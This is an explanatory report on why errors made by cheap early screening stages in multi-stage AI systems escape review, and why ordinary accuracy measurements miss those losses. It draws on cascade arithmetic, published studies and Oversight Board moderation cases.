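# Why errors in early screening stages escape review in multi-stage AI systems

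## What is a multi-stage AI system, and what counts as an early error?

A multi-stage AI system processes a large collection of items in steps. An early stage that needs little computation per item, which may be a filter, a search index or a small classifier, goes through everything and discards most of it. Models that need more computation, or human reviewers, then examine what remains. Search engines, recommender systems, chatbots that look up documents and social networks' moderation systems all work this way, and engineers often call this a cascade or a funnel. Every stage makes mistakes, but when the early stage wrongly discards an item, no later stage can correct the mistake, and often nobody learns that it happened.

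In September 2024, for example, a Facebook post carried an AI-manipulated video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to urge people to download a gambling app. The Oversight Board, which reviews content rulings by Facebook's owner Meta, describes the case in its decision *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*. The post drew more than 600,000 views and over 50 user reports. One user reported it as a scam and then appealed, but Meta prioritised neither the report nor the appeal for human review. Meta disabled a paid advertisement made from the post, but this did not trigger a check of the post itself. Meta examined the post only after the Board selected the case, then agreed that the post broke the fraud rules and removed it.

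A place in the review queue might not have been enough to get the video removed. Meta allows only specialist teams to enforce its rule against impersonating famous people for fraud, a restriction the Board criticised, so an ordinary reviewer could not have removed it on that ground. But the post also broke a separate rule on misleading links, and no reviewer of either kind had judged it before the Board stepped in.

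### Why designers build systems in stages

The main reason to run a cheap model first is cost. Suppose a system has N items, a strong model that costs C per item, and a cheap model that costs c per item. Running the strong model on everything costs N × C. If the cheap model goes first and passes on a share p of the items, the total cost is N × c + p × N × C. As a fraction of the original cost, that is c/C + p.

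Checking a million posts with a strong model at one cent per post costs 10,000 dollars. If a cheap model first screens every post at a hundredth of a cent each and passes on 2% of them, the cheap pass costs 100 dollars and the strong pass 200, so the total is 300 dollars, or 3% of the original. Even if the early stage were free, the total could not fall below a fraction p of the original cost, so once the cheap model's cost is small enough, the only way to save much more is to pass on fewer items.

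Measurements from a working system fit the formula well. *OmniPreRank* (Kou, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at Alibaba that has up to 16,000 candidate advertisements for each request. The full model needs 1,250 billion arithmetic operations to score them all. A shallow version needs about 300 billion, or 24% of that, and passes on 2,000 candidates, or 12.5%. The formula predicts that the two stages together need 36.5% of the full model's operations, or about 456 billion, and the measured figure for two separate rounds is about 460 billion. The saving can be far larger when the early stage needs less computation and passes on fewer items. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a moderation cascade at TikTok uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on every video.

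The same calculation is worse for document search, because the system repeats the work for every question. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) gives prices for a reranker, a model that takes a question and a passage together and scores how well they match. At November 2025 rates, scoring one passage of about 500 tokens (word fragments) cost 0.000025 dollars, so reranking 50 passages cost about an eighth of a cent. Reranking a collection of a million passages would have cost 25 dollars for a single question, and lower prices would reduce both costs by the same proportion. The user would also have had to wait while the system scored the whole collection.

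### Three systems

An online shop's recommender has to choose perhaps ten products to show from millions. *OneTrans-V2* (ByteDance's Global E-Commerce Recommendation Foundation Team, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Retrieval selects thousands of candidates from a catalogue on the scale of a billion items. Pre-ranking gives each candidate a quick score and keeps hundreds. Fine-ranking puts those hundreds in order using richer information, including features that relate the user to the item. All of this has to finish within a few hundred milliseconds, which is too short to compute the richer features for the whole catalogue, whatever the budget. In the production data used for *UniRec* (2026), about 500 items enter pre-ranking and about ten reach the user. If retrieval misses the product the shopper would have bought, fine-ranking never scores it.

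Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model answers from documents fetched by a search step. In a common design, engineers split the document collection into short passages, and a small model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches perhaps a hundred passages with the most similar numbers. A reranker sorts these again, and the system places the best five or so in the language model's prompt. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) describes this sequence of search, reranking and a shortened context as normal in production. The model then writes its answer from those five passages, out of a collection that may contain a million. If the passage with the answer ranked 140th in the first search, neither the reranker nor the language model receives it.

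Moderation systems look for posts that break a platform's rules. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), explains that checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive for a big platform. Platforms therefore keep such models for cases that smaller ones handle badly, such as sarcasm or complex harassment, and flagged content goes on to human reviewers. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, an earlier paper by Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), describes a Google system that started with 400 million advertising images and sent about 400,000 of them, roughly 0.1%, to a large model. The early stage selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with a history of violations or, in some cases, scored above a set level on an older model. It then removed duplicates and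 inactive images and took a varied sample. The system also copied the large model's verdicts to near-identical images, so the verdicts covered more than 0.1% of the images, but an image that resembled nothing the model had reviewed got no verdict from it.

A queue for human review can also be an early stage, even when it follows automated detection. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerns an Instagram video that reportedly used AI to impersonate a real woman. One of Meta's automated systems identified the post the day after it appeared. Two users then reported it, and one of them appealed. Meta prioritised none of these signals for human review.

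### Terms and a worked example

The table below follows 100,000 posts through an imaginary moderation system with one early stage and one later stage.

| Group of posts | Target items | Other items | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All posts | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Screened out by the early stage | 200 | 96,800 | 97,000 |
| Survivors of the early stage | 800 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| Survivors that the later stage rejects | 80 | 2,170 | 2,250 |
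| Survivors that the later stage selects | 720 | 30 | 750 |

A *target item* is an item the whole system is meant to find, such as a rule-breaking post in this example or a relevant document in search. The *base rate* is the share of target items among all items before any screening, which here is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.

The early stage scores each post and passes on those that reach a *threshold*, the minimum score for further examination. Ranking systems often keep a fixed number of items instead, such as the best 100 or 2,000. Items that the early stage passes on are *survivors*, and those whose handling ends there are *screened-out items*. A search engine hides screened-out documents, while a moderation system leaves screened-out posts online.

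*Stage recall* is the share of target items reaching a stage that the stage passes on. For the early stage it is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. For the later stage it is 720 out of 800, or 90%. *End-to-end recall* is the share of all target items that the whole system finds. Here it is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. *Precision* is the share of selected items that are target items. It is about 27% for the early stage (800 of 3,000) and 96% for the later one (720 of 750).

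All these figures depend on a judgement about which items are targets. In *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define targets as the items that user feedback or expert judgement marks as relevant or best, and measure a cascade by the share of them in its final output. Experts can disagree about which items qualify. When Meta's specialists finally examined the Instagram video, they concluded that it broke no rule and only restricted it to adults, but the Oversight Board found that it did break the rules and ordered its removal. The early stage had lost a target item only if the Board's reading is the standard.

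The position of the threshold matters as much as the quality of the model that computes the scores. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) reports on a search model for oblique queries, where the right document may not resemble the query on its surface. On a mathematics task, 87% of the target documents were among the model's top 1,000 results, but only 41% were among its top 100. The same scores therefore give a stage recall of 87% or 41%, depending on where the designer sets the threshold. Keeping 1,000 results instead of 100 gives the reranker ten times as many documents to process.

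### Two kinds of mistake with different consequences

In the table, the early stage makes two kinds of mistake. It passes on 2,200 harmless posts, and it screens out 200 posts that break the rules. The later stage rejects 2,170 of the harmless posts, so only 30 of those 2,200 mistakes affect the outcome. But all 200 of the screened-out violations remain online, because the later stage judges only the posts it receives. Kou and colleagues make the same point about advertising: "candidates filtered out early cannot be recovered downstream".

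In this report, an *early error* occurs when an early stage screens out a target item, as with those 200 posts. The 80 violations that the later stage rejects are also lost, but a more expensive model or a person has at least examined them.

A wrongly passed item mostly costs money. At one cent per check, the 2,200 harmless items that pass add 22 dollars to the bill. Designers can therefore accept an imprecise early stage, and Qiao and colleagues note that a model needs less precision to select candidates for review than to label them. But where the early stage passes on a fixed number of items, each wrongly passed item takes up a place and may push a target item below the cut, so that the target is wrongly rejected.

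The same asymmetry holds when a search step misses a good document. *LUCid* (2026), on assistants that draw on a user's past conversations, notes that a reranker may raise precision among the candidates it receives but cannot restore information that the first search missed. *From Topical Relevance to Answerability* (2026) studied questions asked in conversations and found that the first search sometimes missed passages containing the answer because their wording was not similar enough to the query. A different search method ranked more than half of these passages in its top 100 on both of the study's test collections.

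People outside the pipeline sometimes notice errors the system has missed, but they notice some much more readily than others. Someone whose post a platform wrongly removes usually knows about it and has a reason to object. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists five such users, who appealed after Meta removed posts that used slurs in a positive or self-referential way. The Board classes these cases as summary decisions, meaning that Meta reversed its decision after the Board selected them. The owner's complaint can thus get a wrongly blocked item restored, but only if the appeal reaches someone who will consider it.

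When a harmful post is left online, the person who posted it has no reason to complain, so the platform depends on other users to report it. Those reports then go through an early screening stage of their own, as the 50 reports about the Ronaldo video did. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* describes a similar failure with an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa, posted to Facebook during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran. The video had more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated, and six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it before a user took the case to the Board. A hidden document is even less likely to be discovered, because a searcher who never saw it does not know there is anything to report.

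## Why can a strong later stage not recover what an early stage dropped?

People outside the pipeline seldom bring a lost item back. A short calculation shows how far a better model at a later stage can make up for the loss.

### Multiplying the stage recalls

Suppose a system has to find T target items. The early stage passes on a share r₁ of them, so r₁ × T reach the next stage. That stage passes on a share r₂ of the targets it receives, which leaves r₁ × r₂ × T. Dividing by T gives the end-to-end recall R of the two stages, and every further stage adds a factor:

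R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K

Each factor is calculated only over the target items that survived all earlier stages, so the formula is exact whether or not the stages tend to make the same mistakes. No factor can exceed 1, so the recall of the whole system, R, can never exceed the recall of the first stage, r₁.

Suppose there are 1,000 target items. An early stage keeps 80% of them, and a later stage selects 95% of the targets it receives, so the later stage receives 800 and finds 760. Replacing the later stage with a perfect model would raise the total to 800, a gain of 40. Halving the early stage's misses instead, from 200 to 100, would send 900 targets to the original later stage, which would find 855, a gain of 95.

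The figure of 855 assumes that the later stage does as well on the 100 rescued targets as on the rest. They may well be harder cases, since the early stage missed them before. But the later stage would need to find only 40 of them to bring the total to 800, the most that even a perfect later model could reach if the early stage were left unchanged.

Overall recall is the product of the stages' recall rates, so losing a fifth of the targets that reach the last stage lowers it as much as losing a fifth at the first. But a better last model can select the targets that the old one wrongly rejected, because they still reach it. The designer can rescue a target that the first stage screens out only by changing that stage or what it passes on, and the first stage usually has to run on little compute.

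### The face-detection cascade

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) contains a well-known early use of this arithmetic. Its detector tested windows of many sizes at every position in an image. One run over 130 test images covered about 75 million windows, but the images contained only 507 faces. To save time, the detector applied a series of classifiers, from simple to complex, and dropped a window as soon as any classifier rejected it.

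If each of ten stages passes 99% of the faces that reach it, the chain keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of all faces. If each stage also wrongly passes 30% of the windows without a face, only 0.30¹⁰ of them, or about 6 in a million, get through all ten. The same multiplication that removes nearly all the false alarms also removes faces, so a stage can wrongly pass about 30% of the non-faces it receives but can wrongly reject only about 1% of the faces.

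The finished detector had 38 layers, so each layer had to miss even fewer faces. If each layer passed 99% of faces, the detector would keep only 68% of them. Keeping 90% would require each layer to pass about 99.7%. The first layer used just two simple brightness patterns to reject about half of the non-faces while passing close to 100% of the faces. On average the detector computed only 8 of its 6,060 features for each window.

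Such a cascade need not lose much. Viola and Jones compared a chain of ten small classifiers with a single large one that used the same total number of features. They found little difference in accuracy, and the chain was nearly ten times faster. To keep recall high during training, they lowered each new layer's threshold until the full detector up to that layer found the required share of faces in a validation set.

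They also reached the limit when they plotted the number of faces found against the number of false alarms. They drew the curve by varying the last layer's threshold. Lowering the threshold increased both numbers until the last layer rejected nothing, which is the same as removing that layer. To find more faces, they had to loosen the layer before it.

### When two stages miss the same items

The factor r₂ in the formula is the later stage's recall on the targets that survive the early stage. Testing the later model on targets that the early stage hasn't filtered gives its recall on all targets, which can differ from r₂. If the early model would miss a share m₁ of all targets, the later model a share m₂, and both models the same share m₁₂, the system finds a share 1 − m₁ − m₂ + m₁₂. The table shows the result for 1,000 targets and two models that would each miss 100 of them.

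| How the misses fall | Targets that both models miss | Targets the system finds | Later model's recall on survivors | Early misses the later model would recognise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entirely separate | 0 | 800 | 88.9% | 100 of 100 |
| Independent | 10 | 810 | 90% | 90 of 100 |
| Identical | 100 | 900 | 100% | 0 of 100 |

The system finds the most targets when both stages miss the same ones, because the later stage then loses no additional targets. But this also makes the later model useless for checking the early stage's rejections. If a team used it to check the screened-out items, it would classify all 100 lost targets as correctly rejected, and the team would estimate recall at 100% when it was actually 90%.

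Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. When the researchers used one model to grade another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

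Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because judges often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Across ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. By this formula, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

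The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. If the same held in a cascade with a small early model and a large later one, the result would be close to the independent row of the table. The large model would be a fairly good check on the small one, but the system would find hardly any more targets than if the two erred independently.

But a cheap model can also make much the same errors as an expensive one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied cascades in which a cheap classifier judges every case and passes on only those it is unsure about. Its confident verdicts are final, so its confident errors are never reviewed. They took 84 of the most confident errors made by a classifier named Jev and compared them with the verdicts of three language models on the same cases. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated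 Jev's mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

Sending Jev's confident errors to the language models would therefore have corrected very few of them, and a more expensive model from each vendor repeated nearly as many as the cheaper one did. The cascades mainly saved money. With the vendors' cheaper models as the later stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the threshold in hindsight.

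Some of this agreement may reflect doubtful labels. Several people had rated the cases behind 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they had disagreed on 62 of them, so the models' answers may sometimes have been defensible. Disagreement cannot explain the repeated errors on cases where the raters were unanimous. The 96% also covers only the most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer more often than expected if their errors were independent of Jev's, on all seven sets of graded ratings. The difference was 19 to 34 percentage points on six sets and 9 on the other.

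### A filter in front of Google's overlay detector

In October 2026, Google researchers Huang, Yu and colleagues measured the trade-off directly in *WebOverlay*. They wanted to detect overlays, such as cookie notices and pop-up windows, that hide web page content from a crawler. Their main detector is a vision model that examines three full-width sections of each page. They tested whether an older object detector that needs less compute could run first and reduce the main model's workload.

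The test set had 2,364 full-page screenshots, 420 of them with an overlay. For each threshold of the lightweight detector, the researchers recorded how many pages it would send to the next stage and how many of those had an overlay.

| Threshold of the cheap detector | Pages passed to the main model | Share of overlay pages kept | Overlay pages lost, out of 420 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 0 |
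| 0.10 | 98.9% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 95.0% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 74.7% | 86.4% | 57 |
| 0.30 | 62.6% | 79.0% | 88 |
| 0.40 | 46.7% | 69.0% | 130 |
| 0.50 | 36.4% | 60.2% | 167 |

The early detector's recall is the share of overlay pages it keeps, and the whole system's recall can't be higher. When the detector passed 74.7% of all pages to the main model, it dropped 57 of the 420 overlay pages. A filter that passed the same share of pages at random would have kept 74.7% of the overlay pages, so the detector did only about 12 points better than chance. At the strictest threshold in the table, it dropped 167 overlay pages.

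Without a filter, the main model finds 86.9% of the overlays. Behind a filter that keeps 60.2% of them, the formula for shared misses gives an end-to-end recall between 47% and 60%, depending on how much the two models' misses overlap. If their misses were independent, recall would be 52%. A blind relabelling of some pages showed that the human labels behind all these rates are somewhat biased towards another model's verdicts.

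The filter did badly because it ranked pages badly. Given one page with an overlay and one without, it scored the page with the overlay higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It shrinks every screenshot to a small square, and some pages are 20 times as tall as they are wide, so a small button on a long page becomes a blur. It also detects objects by drawing boxes around them, which does not suit an overlay that dims the entire page. An even smaller model gave nearly every page a score close to 0.5, so any threshold either let most pages through or discarded many overlays.

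The filter also saved little money. Running the main model costs about 63 dollars per million pages, so skipping a quarter of them saves at most 16 dollars, minus the cost of running the filter. If overlays were as common as in the test set, the filter would drop about 24,000 overlay pages per million, though the main model would have missed some of these anyway. Huang and colleagues recommend running the main model on every page when missed overlays matter, and using the filter only to limit costs at peak load.

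### When an early stage improves the result

The filter in Google's test could only lose overlays, but in document search a good early stage can help the system find more targets. It does this by removing *distractors*, the irrelevant passages that compete with the right one for a place in the results.

Chen, Hou and Rui (2026), in *When Rerankers Work Together*, tested this on NoLiMa, a benchmark that places a fact in a long stretch of book text and asks a question that shares no wording with the fact. Each system had to cut a text of about 32,000 tokens to at most 30% of its length, and a language model then answered from what was left. The researchers compared two-stage systems with each of their stages working alone, across 870 cases.

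In the table, the cheap scorer is a small model that works from stored numerical representations of the sentences, and BM25 is a standard word-matching method. CrossEncoder, a reranker that uses more compute, processes the question and a sentence together. ColBERTv2 compares them token by token. In every two-stage system in the table, the early stage sent half of the sentences to the later stage.

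| System | Cases in which the fact survived | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| CrossEncoder alone | 50.7% | 21.5% |
| Cheap scorer alone | 86.1% | 31.5% |
| Cheap scorer, then CrossEncoder | 72.5% | 28.5% |
| BM25, then CrossEncoder | 44.7% | 19.3% |
| ColBERTv2 alone | 79.0% | 29.5% |
| Cheap scorer, then ColBERTv2 | 91.5% | 34.1% |

Putting a lightweight scorer in front of CrossEncoder raised the share of correct answers by 7 percentage points and made selection 1.58 times as fast. The scorer passed on the fact in 97.1% of cases, and the final result could not exceed that limit. CrossEncoder kept the fact in 74.7% of those cases, so it survived both stages in 72.5% of all cases. The gain came from CrossEncoder keeping the fact more often. When it selected from the whole text, it ranked so many distractors above the fact that in about half the cases the fact did not fit into the 30% that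 was kept. Once the scorer had removed half of the sentences, fewer distractors competed for that space. When the scorer passed on 70% of the sentences instead of 50%, the fact survived in only 62.8% of cases.

Compared with using the low-compute scorer alone, adding CrossEncoder after it lowered the fact's survival rate by 13.6 points and the share of correct answers by 3 points. A team that compared the two-stage system only with CrossEncoder would see a clear improvement, and might not notice that it could do better by removing CrossEncoder, the more compute-intensive stage. By contrast, combining the scorer with ColBERTv2 worked better than using either alone.

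Distractors also harm the model that writes the answer. The language model answered 95% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant sentences, but 22% when given the full text, which always contained the fact. NoLiMa makes this effect unusually large. On HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one piece of evidence, Chen and colleagues kept all the evidence and added distractors, and accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points from about 68%. The gain from an early stage also varied. On a third set of questions, the low-compute scorer improved the results of another reranker, Provence, but made no significant difference to CrossEncoder's.

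*Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (Huo, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence from ordinary web search. It measured the quality of the top ten results for 1,000 queries as a reranker received more candidates, up to 1,000 per query. For many queries, quality stopped improving at some point, and for some it fell. When the first search used SPLADE, a strong method, the best number of candidates for one reranker averaged only about 20. A second reranker did better with long lists from SPLADE, and quality mostly levelled off instead of falling.

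These averages come from choosing the best number for each query after seeing the results. Most standard methods for predicting how well a search will go were little help in choosing that number in advance. Having a language model first grade the top ten results of the initial search worked better. With BM25, a simpler first search, this cut the average number of candidates from 1,000 to about 330 with no loss of quality. But quality was measured only on the top ten results. A short list that is enough for someone who needs a few good documents can still leave out much of what a lawyer or medical reviewer must find.

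In both studies, the later stage ranks items against one another for a limited number of places, so removing a distractor can make room for a target. Google's main model assesses each page separately, so dropping one page does not change the result for another. A filter in front of such a model may remove some false alarms, but it cannot raise recall. Even when places are limited, the early stage has to be good at keeping targets. BM25 kept the fact in only 62.3% of the NoLiMa cases, and CrossEncoder did worse after BM25 filtering than on its own.

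## Why do ordinary accuracy measurements miss these losses?

To calculate an early stage's recall, a team needs to know how many target items the stage screened out, and the system's records do not contain that number. Teams test their systems on items whose correct answers they know. Most of these items passed the early stage, and then a reviewer, a customer or a stronger model examined them.

In the imaginary moderation system described earlier, measured recall is 90% on a test set drawn from items that passed the early stage, although the whole system finds only 72% of violations. Suppose the early stage gets much worse and passes on 400 of the 1,000 violations instead of 800. If the later stage still selects nine in ten of those it receives, measured recall stays at 90% while end-to-end recall halves to 36%. TikTok's researchers drew a test set for their moderation cascade this way.

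Overall accuracy, the share of all posts that the system handles correctly, can even appear to rise when the early stage gets worse. If the team counts every screened-out post as correctly rejected, it sees only the later stage's 80 missed violations and 30 false alarms, so accuracy appears to be 99.89%. With the worse early stage, the later stage receives fewer violations and misses only 40. If it still raises 30 false alarms, apparent accuracy rises to 99.93%.

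### Outcomes known only for those let through

A screened-out post has a score but no verdict unless someone reviews it anyway. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. *Selective labels* are true outcomes that we know only for the cases an earlier decision let through. In their bail example, the court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person. A model may predict that a jailed defendant would have returned, but the court's records cannot confirm or refute the prediction.

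A team can use the labels of items that pass an early stage to work out what a stricter threshold would lose, but not what a looser one would gain. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a lender with the same problem. It wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the lender could check repayment records to see who was right. It had no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved, because those loans were never made.

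Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, so the court knows how all 900 behaved. To test a model at a release rate of 80%, the researchers treat the 100 released defendants the model rates riskiest as if they had stayed in jail. They count how many of the other 800 failed to return and divide by 1,000. They can compare the result with the failure rate of a human judge who releases 80% of defendants.

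This works only if cases reach the judges more or less at random, so that the lenient judge's defendants resemble the other judges' defendants, and if the lenient judge has heard enough cases. The model should also agree with most of that judge's 100 refusals, because otherwise it would have released people whose outcomes nobody knows. The method cannot test release rates above the lenient judge's own 90%.

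*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares an algorithm with real bail decisions, partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime.

An automated early stage rarely allows this kind of comparison because it usually applies one rule to every item, so there is no more lenient judge to learn from. If a platform had used a looser threshold for a few weeks, it would have labels for the extra items that passed, but still none for items below that threshold. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and give formal conditions under which several decision-makers are enough for an exact answer. One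 condition is that nearly every kind of case has some chance of getting a label, which a fixed threshold rules out for everything below it. They describe the full set of assumptions as overly strong, and derive upper and lower bounds for when those assumptions fail.

Human decisions can break the same condition. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for bail, so assigning a different judge would not reveal what they would have done if released. They propose treating cases that experts consistently reject as correctly rejected. In a test with partly simulated outcomes from a child-welfare hotline, a model's poor performance became visible only after they added such cases to the test set. But the proposal assumes that the experts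 are right. A team that used it to check an early stage would be assuming that the stage makes no confident mistakes, which is what the team needs to find out.

Without such an assumption, an evaluator can only give a range. If a looser threshold would pass on another 1,000 unlabelled posts, they could contain anywhere from 0 to 1,000 extra violations. D'Amour reviews work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows such a range with data from a randomised trial of two decision systems. Each system reveals some outcomes that the other leaves unknown, so combining their data gives a tighter range than using the more lenient system alone.

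### Checking a few of the rejected cases

Medical screening has a closely related problem called *verification bias*. Doctors usually biopsy patients with an abnormal scan and seldom those with a normal one, so estimates of the scan's accuracy are biased. But doctors do biopsy a few patients with normal scans, which makes a correction possible.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. The last column scales up the biopsy results to cover everyone with the same scan result.

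| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50/75 × 100 = 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5/40 × 400 = 50 |

Doctors call recall *sensitivity*. Among biopsied patients, the scan flagged 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. The estimate for all 500 patients is 66.7 out of 116.7, or 57%. The share of healthy patients with a normal scan is 58% among those biopsied, but an estimated 91% among all 500. Measuring accuracy only in biopsied patients therefore hides many missed cancers and overstates the rate of false alarms.

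The correction depends heavily on a few patients, because each cancer that doctors find among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represents ten cancers in the full group of 400. The next table varies only the number of cancers found among those 40.

| Missed cancers found in 40 biopsies | Estimated missed cancers among 400 patients | Corrected sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
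| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Small differences like these arise by chance. Cronin and Vickers calculate that repeating the study could easily give a corrected figure anywhere from about 40% to 75%. They found the same weakness in published research. A 2004 study by Dannecker and colleagues evaluated a self-sampling test for cervical cancer. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after a definitive examination of 122 of its 435 participants found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. A heart-scan study by Miller and colleagues reported a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which was much more stable because the study had found 32 missed cases. Finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the figure only to 68% or 62%.

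Even a large study can estimate accuracy imprecisely if it checks few negatives. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people, of whom 10% had a definitive test. They estimated the screening test's *AUC*, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 people who all had the definitive test would have been about as precise.

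This is even harder for early stages in AI systems because targets are so rare among the items they discard. In the moderation example, only 200 of the 97,000 screened-out posts are violations, or about 1 in 485. A team that checked 40 of them at random would have a 92% chance of finding no violations. If it found none, the corrected estimate of the early stage's recall would be 100%, when the true recall is 80%.

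Scaling up also requires that the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones with the same test result. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that standard corrections, including the one Cronin and Vickers use, assume that the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result and recorded characteristics such as age, not on the disease itself or unrecorded symptoms. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because they looked ill, 5 cancers in 40 would be too high a rate for the other 360, and the true sensitivity would be above 57%. Some methods can handle such cases, but one of them requires knowing how much more often doctors check the sick than the healthy. Researchers rarely know this, so they try several values and get a range of estimates.

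User reports on a social network have the same problem. People report posts that look wrong to them, so a team can't assume that the other posts the early stage screened out violate the rules at the same rate as the reported ones.

A model can do well on checked cases but fail on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied three models that screen electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a blocked heart artery. Among patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination, the models predicted who would need an artery reopened or bypassed with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, they predicted serious heart events within 30 days with an AUC of only 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

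Doctors usually give a patient with a normal ECG the invasive examination only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or an abnormal blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model can learn from them to treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger. Among untested patients, that pattern disappears or reverses.

The two AUC figures measure different outcomes because nobody knows the state of an untested patient's arteries. This difference may explain some of the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it, since models trained to recognise heart attacks that do show up on an ECG still had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71.

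### Documents that no search system retrieved

Search researchers cannot ask people to judge every document for every query, so they use *pooling*, in which people judge only the top results from several search systems (*Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, 2026). In one multilingual evaluation, the depth varied between years and systems, with some contributing their top 25 documents per query and others their top 50 or 100 (*NeuCLIRBench*, 2025). Researchers then treat every document outside the pool as irrelevant, an assumption that *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) states explicitly.

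Suppose a collection has 100 documents relevant to a query, and the participating systems together retrieve 60 of them. The other 40 count as irrelevant because they never enter the pool. A system that finds 48 of the 60 therefore gets a recall of 80%, although it has found only 48% of all the relevant documents. The pool leaves out more relevant documents when the systems make similar mistakes.

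Pooling can also penalise a new system for finding documents that the old ones missed. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) calls a new system's unjudged results "holes". It measures them by treating an existing team's systems as if they had not contributed to the pool, then counting how many of their results would be unjudged and how many of those are relevant.

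*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) ran a similar test on four datasets, leaving out one of six families of search models at a time. It scored each system's top ten results from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant documents near the top. On TREC-COVID, a collection of Covid-19 research, leaving out a family's documents lowered scores by as much as 0.055 and reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems. On FiQA, a financial dataset, it reversed 8 pairs. It reversed 1 pair on another financial dataset and none on a general one, because different families retrieved many of the same documents in those two datasets.

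When a language model judged the new documents each time a system joined the comparison, all 19 reversals disappeared. This makes the comparison fairer, but a relevant document that no system retrieves still counts as irrelevant.

The problem can make a test collection unsuitable. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the best-known search evaluations, discourages the use of its 2021 Deep Learning collection because the number of documents had grown so much that the pool no longer covered enough of them.

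### Why the early score looks weaker among survivors

When an early stage is measured only on the items it passed, its recall is always 100%, because the sample excludes every target it rejected. Yet its scores may seem to carry little information. When a team keeps only items with high scores, the remaining scores differ less from one another and so predict less about the outcome, an effect called *range restriction*.

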